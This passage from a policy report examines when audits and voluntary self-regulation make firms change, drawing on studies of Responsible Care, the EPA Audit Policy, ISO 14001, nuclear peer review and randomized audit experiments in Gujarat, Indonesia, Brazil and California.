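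That chance may be hard to reach because a penalty depends on several steps. If the auditor returns half the time, spots the missing change in 60% of those visits, and obtains a penalty in 40% of those cases, then p, the chance of a penalty, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. With a penalty five times the cost of the work, the expected penalty is only 60% of that cost, so the firm does nothing.

The firm's acceptance is not a term in the condition, so it matters only if it changes one of the terms. A written promise might raise s if a regulator treats a broken promise more harshly than the same failure without a promise. With a penalty of £1.5 million, the firm would act once p passed 0.10. For recommendations that go beyond the law, s may be close to zero, in which case the firm will act only if the change pays for itself.

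The cooperative account explains acceptance largely by b, the benefit of making the change. An audit can show managers a benefit they had missed, for example by finding a fault that was driving customers away. Managers may also value doing what they think is right. If that is worth more than £150,000 to them in this example, they will make the change without any threat.

A small addition to the example shows why decoupling can be tempting. Let p be 0.20, which is high enough for the firm to act. Now suppose that the firm could write a new policy for £5,000, change nothing else, and halve its chance of a penalty because the auditor mostly reads documents at follow-up. The firm has three choices:

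- Doing nothing has an expected cost of £200,000.
- Making the change costs £150,000, after the savings.
- Writing the policy alone costs £5,000 plus an expected penalty of £100,000, or £105,000 in all.

The firm writes the policy and does nothing more. The auditor could prevent this by checking the work itself, so that writing the policy alone no longer lowers the risk.

### What does acceptance tell an observer?

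Outsiders can see whether a firm accepted the recommendations, but they usually cannot see its costs or intentions. Acceptance is weak evidence that a firm intends to act if firms with no such intention would also have accepted.

If 200 firms each accept one recommendation but only half intend to carry it out, an observer who picks a firm at random has a 50% chance of finding one that intends to act. The chance was the same before the firms accepted, so the observer cannot use acceptance to tell which firms intend to act.

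Suppose instead that 95% of the sincere firms accept and only 60% of the insincere ones do. Then 95 sincere and 60 insincere firms accept, so about 61% of the 155 that accept mean to act. Refusals are more revealing here, since only five of the 45 firms that refuse, or 11%, mean to act.

The table shows how the answer changes with other made-up rates.

| Sincere firms that accept | Other firms that accept | Accepting firms that mean to act |
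|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% |

In the last row, acceptance is a slightly bad sign. This could happen if firms that take their promises seriously turn down recommendations they can't carry out, while careless firms agree to everything. A 100% acceptance rate might then deserve more suspicion than a rate of 85%.

An observer would therefore learn more from an audit in which firms can refuse without embarrassment but must explain why. Among the 45 refusals above, the five sincere firms look the same as the other 40 until they give their reasons. A firm might say that it already prevents the problem in another way, which an auditor can check. Another might say that the change would cost £200,000 and protect very few people, which outsiders can judge. If a firm offers no good reason, observers learn something from that too.

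Permission to refuse is not enough, because a firm that does not intend to act will still accept if accepting has no consequences. The drop from 60% to 20% in the table depends on such firms having a reason to refuse. They would have one if each acceptance led to a deadline, a check and a published result, since a broken promise would then look worse than an honest refusal. The police forces had some freedom to refuse but rejected only about 3% of the ICO's recommendations, perhaps because the advice was good or because they saw no advantage in refusing.

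### Firms that mean to act but do not

The calculations treat a firm as one person with a fixed intention, which is often wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that managers tend to show their best selves when an inspector is present, and that the wish for profit may return after the inspector leaves. The person who accepts may also be a privacy officer with no control over the engineers who would do the work. In both cases the firm's acceptance was sincere at the time. Intentions can also improve, since Meyer and Rowan's remark about people working behind the scenes implies that a public promise may sometimes create a commitment the firm didn't have before.

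Lack of capacity is a more serious problem for the model. Scholz came to believe that simple deterrence models, which assume well-informed firms, clear rules and capable enforcers, capture only a small part of how companies behave. Managers often lack the time, knowledge or skill to do what they want. A firm may have nobody who knows how to make a change, even one that would pay for itself. Such a firm needs advice, staff or a longer deadline. A higher penalty will not help it and may take money it needed for the work.

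Acceptance is also weaker evidence of change when firms may lack the capacity to act. Of the 155 firms that accepted, 95 meant to act. If 40% of those 95 lack the staff or money to finish by the deadline, only 57 firms will do the work, or 37% of those that accepted. The other 38 firms that meant to act will have promised honestly but failed to deliver. An auditor could find some of them early by asking each firm, when it accepts, who will do the work and whether the money is budgeted.

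## Have voluntary audit and self-regulation schemes in other industries improved results?

Some have, but results vary with the scheme and with what researchers measured. American chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme cut their pollution no faster than comparable companies outside it, and by one estimate the programme made them pollute more. But it may have prevented some serious accidents. Factories that reported their own violations to the US environmental regulator later had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, and factories with certified environmental management systems complied with clean air law better than they otherwise would have.

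Some of these schemes used outside auditors, while in others firms audited themselves. Both kinds are relevant to consensual audits because firms could legally decline to join, and researchers could compare those that joined with hundreds or thousands that did not. The researchers also looked at outcomes such as pollution and accidents, whereas the ICO has not published outcomes for the firms it audited.

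### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

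The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a firm had to cut. The business scholars King and Lenox observed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

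King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Their figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which larger American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, and scored each plant on the difference:

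relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

In a made-up example, a plant releases 130 units of pollution when 100 would be expected for its size and type, so it scores 30. The next year it releases only 115, but similar plants have improved so much that the expected figure is 80. Its score rises to 35 because it has fallen further behind similar plants, even though it pollutes less.

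Something like this seems to have happened to the members of Responsible Care. They improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success, because the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

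In a second analysis by King and Lenox, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis had little data, because it relied on firms that joined or left the programme, and few did. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not helped its members cut pollution faster, and less confident that it had slowed them down.

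The programme may also have affected firms outside it. King and Lenox suggested that it might have drawn the attention of campaigners and customers to non-members, giving those firms a reason to clean up. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect on the industry as a whole.

Selection effects are a further difficulty. Larger companies and those with well-known names were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more reputation to protect. King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. Some may have wanted help, and others may have joined because a firm that follows the same code as everyone else is harder to single out. Or members may have only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions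 more carefully.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which here are influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If many such plants do better or worse than similar non-members, the programme is a likely cause.

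Membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset between three and four years of that decline.

The method fails if a firm that learns to cut pollution in New Jersey uses the same technique in Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey would then directly affect pollution in Louisiana. The estimate also changed as the study developed. In an earlier version with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not meaningfully reduce its members' pollution than to conclude that it increased it.

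King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the plants' own reports of how their output had changed. In the earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note that they found these reports unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used yearly employee counts, which are an imperfect guide to output but probably a better one.

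### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even at the lower estimate, the programme would have saved about $180 million a year.

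The gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides, shows that member plants had more accidents than non-members.

| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-member plants, recorded | 1.12 |
| Member plants, recorded | 1.59 |
| Member plants, as predicted by the main model | 1.32 |
| The same plants without the programme, as predicted by the main model | 4.31 |

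The larger estimate implies that without the programme, member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants. That is possible, since members tended to run bigger and dirtier plants, but it is a large claim to base on a statistical model. The study counted only the 304 accidents in 14 years that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The main result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all.

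If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is money. Accidents cost a firm money through damage, legal claims and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent them by paying attention, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Cutting pollution tends to require new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the database, so firms could release them without penalty. In the condition k < b + p × s, safety had a low cost, k, and a high benefit to the firm, b, while pollution control had a high cost, a low benefit and often no penalty.

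Responsible Care may have helped by directing managers' attention to safety, as Scholz argued inspections do. Chief executives had to sign a report on their firm's record and face their counterparts at quarterly regional meetings. Plants also had to audit their own safety. These measures didn't require an outside auditor, and they may have been enough where the firm already had good reasons to act.

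### What outside certification added

Critics of the early programme often blamed its reliance on self-assessment. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, for example, warned against copying the pre-2002 version because it did not require independent certification. By then, the association had already made certification mandatory. It announced the requirement in 2002, introduced it in 2005 and gave all members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

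Two studies tested whether outside certification made a voluntary scheme in the chemical industry more effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at member plants after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

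Certification may still have had some effect despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect, and if the programme had already prevented many accidents, there may have been fewer left to prevent. But large improvements from certification would probably have shown up in at least one of the two studies.

One explanation is that a company could earn a certificate by showing that it had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress towards them, without having to reach any particular level of emissions. This fits Power's complaint about auditing, since a company could have an excellent system for monitoring a modest goal.

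Another explanation is that by the time audits began, the law required non-members to do most of what the programme required of its members, so certification had less to change. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

### Firms that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995. Under the policy, a firm that audits itself and reports a violation it finds can have its penalty reduced or waived. The firm normally has 21 days to report the violation and 60 days to correct it, and it must take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003, ranging from missing paperwork to failure to install legally required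 air pollution controls.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether these facilities then became cleaner. They compared 688 facilities that had reported themselves with more than 19,000 that had not. They matched each self-reporting facility with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then counted "one-time releases", which are toxic releases from events such as a ruptured tank. An internal audit might well prevent these, for instance by finding that the wall around a storage tank is too low to contain a spill.

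After reporting themselves, facilities had 20% fewer one-time releases than expected based on the comparison group. They had averaged 1.7 releases a year beforehand, so this meant about one fewer every three years.

Almost all of the improvement was at facilities with clean records. Releases fell by 23% at facilities with no recent violations or enforcement actions and by 7% at those with at least one, and the smaller drop could easily have been chance. The difference between the two groups was only on the edge of statistical significance, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that self-auditing may do more for firms that are already competent than for the firms regulators worry about.

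Inspectors appear to have drawn the same distinction between facilities with clean and poor records. Some people at the agency told Toffel and Short that they saw self-reporting as a sign of further trouble, but facilities that reported themselves received 17% fewer inspections afterwards. The reduction was 23% for facilities with clean records, while those with poor records saw no measurable reduction.

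The main weakness is that a firm may report itself because it has already decided to improve. A new environmental manager might report old violations and repair the tanks, but would have repaired them without the policy. Matching on past inspections cannot rule this out. The facilities also reported their own releases, and fewer inspections meant less chance of catching an omission. In the journal version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that firms that reported themselves improved both their compliance and environmental performance.

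Even if the policy did not cause the improvement, the regulator could learn something useful about a firm from a self-reported violation. Self-reporting differs in this way from accepting an auditor's recommendation. Admitting a violation is risky because it draws the regulator's attention, so careless firms, which may have other things to hide, have a reason to keep quiet. Toffel and Short argued that joining most voluntary programmes reveals little about a firm, because regulators try to make them easy and attractive to join.

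### Certified environmental management

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to set environmental goals and check its progress. To be certified, a facility must pass an outside audit. The standard sets requirements for these procedures but no limit on pollution, and the same is true of the certificates that Responsible Care later modelled on it.

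The results are nevertheless more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without joining. This held after accounting for each facility's past compliance and the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification. In separate work, summarised in a draft by Vidovic and colleagues, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. They suggested that outside audits could improve compliance even when the public never sees the findings. If they are right, the ICO's edtech audits could still have improved compliance even though it kept the reports confidential.

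Other researchers have found smaller benefits or none. The same draft describes a 2005 study by King and colleagues in which certification was not associated with lower emissions, and a 2009 study by Russo in which emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified. Some of the more enthusiastic early studies relied on questionnaires. In two of them, the people judging whether certification had worked had probably decided to seek it themselves. The AI recruitment firms that rated the ICO's audits highly were in a similar position.

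An average can also hide large differences between sites. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be effective for large firms. In a conference version of the study, they reported that certification reduced on-site toxic releases at the 10% of sites that released the most. It did not reduce the waste that sites sent elsewhere. This might satisfy a regulator that wanted to cut total pollution, since the worst sites matter most, but the regulator could infer little about a typical site's emissions from its certificate.

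Certification seemed to help under ISO 14001 but not under Responsible Care, even though the audits were so similar. The firms' reasons for taking part may explain the difference. A facility generally sought ISO 14001 because its managers or customers wanted it, whereas chemical companies had to accept certification or leave their trade association. Audits may work better when managers want them. Or managers who want an audit may be the kind who would have improved anyway, and researchers may not have fully controlled for that difference, in which case the ISO 14001 results are too favourable.

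### Peer review in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. American nuclear power companies set it up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it sends teams to review how its members run their plants. The standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all the companies.

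Chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, so shared exposure cannot be the whole explanation. King and Lenox drew on Rees's work to explain why Responsible Care had disappointed, and pointed to several differences between the two industries. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, which made it easier for them to watch one another. Regulation also limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less.

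The most important difference was probably the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could not close a plant, but it could report its reviewers' findings to the commission. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Although there were only two referrals, every company would have known about them. This arrangement is close to the pyramid of responses that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

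Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but could not compare members with non-members as the chemical studies did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that this comparison is impossible when nearly every company in a small industry joins a scheme at about the same time. Nuclear plants might have become safer after 1979 even without INPO, because that year's accident had alarmed the commission, the companies and the public. A voluntary scheme that covered every frontier AI developer would be equally hard to evaluate.

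### What separates the successes from the failures?

The table compares the schemes by who checked the firms and what could happen to one that did nothing.

| Scheme | Who checked | Pressure to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification: pollution | The firms | Disapproval from other members | No reduction, and possibly an increase |
| Responsible Care before certification: accidents | The firms | The cost of accidents, and disapproval from other members | Probably fewer accidents |
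| Responsible Care after certification | Outside auditors | Possible loss of membership | No detectable change |
| EPA Audit Policy | The firms, with a regulator able to inspect | Legal penalties | Fewer accidental releases, mainly at firms with clean records |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate | Better legal compliance, with mixed results on pollution |
| Nuclear peer review | INPO's review teams | Referral to a regulator that could close the plant | Safer plants, in Rees's judgement |

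The clearest pattern is that voluntary schemes seem to do better when a firm would suffer for ignoring a problem, either because a regulator could punish it or because the problem itself is expensive. Responsible Care did worst on pollution, where neither condition reliably held. Other voluntary schemes have often had mixed results too. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 review of voluntary environmental programmes by Darnall and Sides, who found that participants did not improve more than non-participants.

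King similarly wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and also need clear and impartial evaluation of whether members comply. In their study of Responsible Care, he and Lenox had proposed that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association has legal and practical difficulty punishing its own members.

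Outside evaluation has a weaker record of improving results than pressure does. Chemical companies appear to have reduced accidents before they had outside evaluation, and did not measurably improve once they had it. What the evaluators examine may matter more than whether they are involved. Publishing a company's emissions might give it a new reason to reduce them, while confirming that it has a procedure for reducing them does not. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law made plants report their toxic releases, and they noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

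This pattern could easily mislead because it rests on so few schemes. Nuclear power differs from chemicals in its technology, competition and regulator, and any of these might explain INPO's success. The firms with the most to lose from ignoring a problem may also be the best managed. Researchers need to change one part of an audit and keep the rest the same to find out which features matter.

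## Which features of an audit make firms change?

Firms change most reliably when someone who does not depend on them is likely to find a problem, and when they will face consequences if they do not fix it. The best evidence comes from experiments that varied who appointed and paid the auditor, or how likely an audit was. Extra inspections did little in one experiment where heavy penalties were rare. The evidence on publicity, advance notice and binding contracts is weaker.

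Most of these experiments involved compulsory audits, because a government can pick sites at random without their consent. The experiments show whether a feature works on organisations that can't refuse it, but not how many firms would still volunteer for an audit that included it.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a certified private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and recommends improvements. The auditor's report goes to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, an auditor can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports, and the regulator can close a factory that breaks its pollution limits.

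The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements. Factories could also shop around for a lenient auditor, which gave auditors a reason to become known for leniency.

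Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
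- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of these factories, without warning the auditors, to compare reported and actual pollution under both arrangements.

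Under the old arrangement, the auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the back-checkers found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures fell just inside the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Back-check readings |
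|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

The gap between the columns shrank under the new arrangement but did not disappear, so some auditors were probably still inventing figures. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%.

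Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. For one common measure of water pollution, it was nearly seven times the legal limit, so a fall of that size would be larger than the limit.

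The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the result about honesty. It was partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limits also barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest auditing made the regulator more likely to learn about a violation, which mattered most to factories likely to face a large penalty. A factory slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost its electricity in less than 10% of cases, but one at more than ten times the limit did so in over 70%.

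Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. But they followed it for only two years, and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Which part of the Gujarat package mattered?

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few factories to test each change alone, and some changes would probably have achieved little without the others. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, factories could have kept choosing lenient ones. If auditors had received higher fees without back-checks, they could have kept inventing readings.

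Reported pollution at the factories with assigned auditors fell gradually during the first year, probably because the factories were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, while reported pollution at the other factories did not jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

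Duflo and colleagues also found tentative evidence that back-checks made auditors more accurate. Auditors working for the comparison factories had no reason to expect back-checks, but once a back-checker had visited one of their clients, their readings at the comparison factories improved, probably because they realised that somebody might check them there too.

This experiment therefore supports the whole package much more strongly than any one part. A company that let a central fund pay its auditor, but still chose the auditor itself, could not cite the experiment as proof that its audit would be honest.

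### What supply-chain auditors report

Clothing and electronics brands commonly pay private auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cited this case and investigated why some audits report more violations than others. They analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

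The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, such as blocked exits or excessive working hours. Auditors recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggested that returning auditors may look mainly for the problems they already know about or grow friendly with the managers.

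An 8% difference is small compared with the distortion in Gujarat, perhaps because of who controlled the auditor's appointment. In the supply chains, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so an auditor had a reason to satisfy the brand even when the factory paid. In Gujarat, the factory paid the auditor and could replace it. Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays, although neither study tested this directly.

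The supply-chain results are less reliable than those of an experiment because nobody assigned payment at random. But Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so fixed differences between factories cannot explain the results. The auditing company also said that it formed its teams mainly by language and availability, not by how strict it wanted them to be.

### The chance of an audit

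An audit can change behaviour before the auditor arrives. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told a randomly selected group of villages that an audit was certain, after they had received their funding but before they started building.

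Olken measured the result by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with a separate estimate of the likely cost, which did not rely on the village's accounts or the auditors' reports. His engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and other staff asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages.

About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages that expected only the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected an audit for certain. Olken's overall estimate was a reduction of about eight percentage points, but the size depended on the method of analysis. One version gave a difference of only five points, which could have been chance.

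The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction. Some villages had an audit both during and after construction, and others only after the engineers had measured the road. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, so the reduction probably did not come from auditors ordering repairs. The villages also appear to have spent more on the roads rather than just tidying up their accounts, although the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

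But even when villages knew they would be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Olken attributed this to the limits of what the auditors could prove. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most of these were procedural, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

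The paperwork was still worth checking, because villages with better administrative scores from the auditors tended to have less money missing, according to the engineers' separate measurements. This partly answers Power's complaint that auditors check systems instead of the work itself. Good records can be a sign of good work, even though an auditor who looks only at records may be unable to prove wrongdoing.

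Officials also found another way to benefit. The audits examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and villages that were certain to be audited gave more project jobs to officials' relatives. Hiring relatives is not always corrupt, since an official worried about an audit might want workers he trusts. But the increase gives auditors a reason to check just outside their scope, because a firm may move a problem there instead of solving it.

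### What happens after a bad report

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery for audits of how they spend federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two inspecting accounts, construction sites and public services, and the government publishes their reports online. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had already had one. Because a lottery chose both groups, the earlier audit probably caused any difference between them.

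Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before, which is evidence that an audit can have an effect years later. Mayors may have concluded from that experience that another audit was more likely than they had thought.

Legal consequences appear to explain most of the fall in corruption. An audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of mayors' choices to separate the effect of the legal threat from that of elections, and attributed 72% of the fall to the legal threat. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the 8% fall itself.

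The audits did not reduce mismanagement, which Avis and colleagues measured separately from corruption. A mayor who fears prosecution can stop taking bribes but may still not know how to run a clinic well, which fits Scholz's point about managers who lack time or skill.

In an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, described by Avis and colleagues, Brazil's auditing agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. This temporarily raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, which suggests that an audit need not be certain to have an effect.

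### Do inspections prevent injuries?

Evidence from private employers is especially useful because, unlike governments and villages, they compete for customers. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), Levine's testimony to a congressional committee, reported that the inspections reduced injuries without a detectable loss of jobs.

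Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a firm's chance of survival.

The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims instead of the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, so a firm might record more injuries after an inspection even if fewer people were hurt. Similarly, if an auditor persuaded an AI company to report security failures properly, the number of recorded failures might rise even if its security improved.

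The inspections were random, but the study was not quite a true experiment. The U.S. Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers did not know which unselected firms had been in the draw, so they had to build their comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The department therefore rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that did have a usable lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports results for 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Over about four years, selection for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, called the result highly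 suggestive but not yet strong.

The federal trial is the better guide to a typical effect because it was larger and used a real lottery. It may still understate the effect, since 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery had an inspection within three years anyway. It also counted only the more serious injuries. Still, relying on the California result alone would probably mean expecting too much of a single inspection.

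Both studies concerned compulsory inspections. The federal safety agency also runs a voluntary programme whose members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but Levine explained that this proves little because firms must have below-average injury rates to join and to stay in. If 100 average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries by chance, and only those could become members, so the programme would look successful even though it had prevented no injuries.

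### When more inspections did little

Alongside the audit experiment, the same four economists tested whether an Indian environmental regulator could reduce pollution by inspecting more often. They doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. These factories only slightly improved their compliance (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

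The 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that the factories in the experiment were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. The programme would have looked like a success if measured by inspections and citations.

Much of the difficulty came from where the extra inspectors went. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random visits were less likely to reach these extreme polluters, which bore most of the cost of regulation. The 2014 version estimated that an average inspection in the experiment therefore cost a factory only about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

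Duflo and colleagues used a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew too little about which factories were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More accurate audits could provide that information, so the results of the two experiments are fairly consistent.

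Random visits worked in Indonesia and Brazil but achieved little in India. Officials who had stolen could face public disgrace in Indonesia and prosecution in Brazil, and Indonesia also raised the chance of an audit from small to certain. An Indian factory slightly over its limit had little to fear from another visit because heavy penalties for such factories were rare. Under the condition for carrying out a recommendation, a higher chance of discovery has little effect when the penalty is close to zero.

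Random selection is still valuable for back-checks, because an auditor who knew which readings a back-checker would repeat could measure those carefully and invent the rest. An auditing programme with limited time might therefore send its auditors to the riskiest places and randomly pick which audits to repeat.

### Does a firm's record affect whether it follows through?

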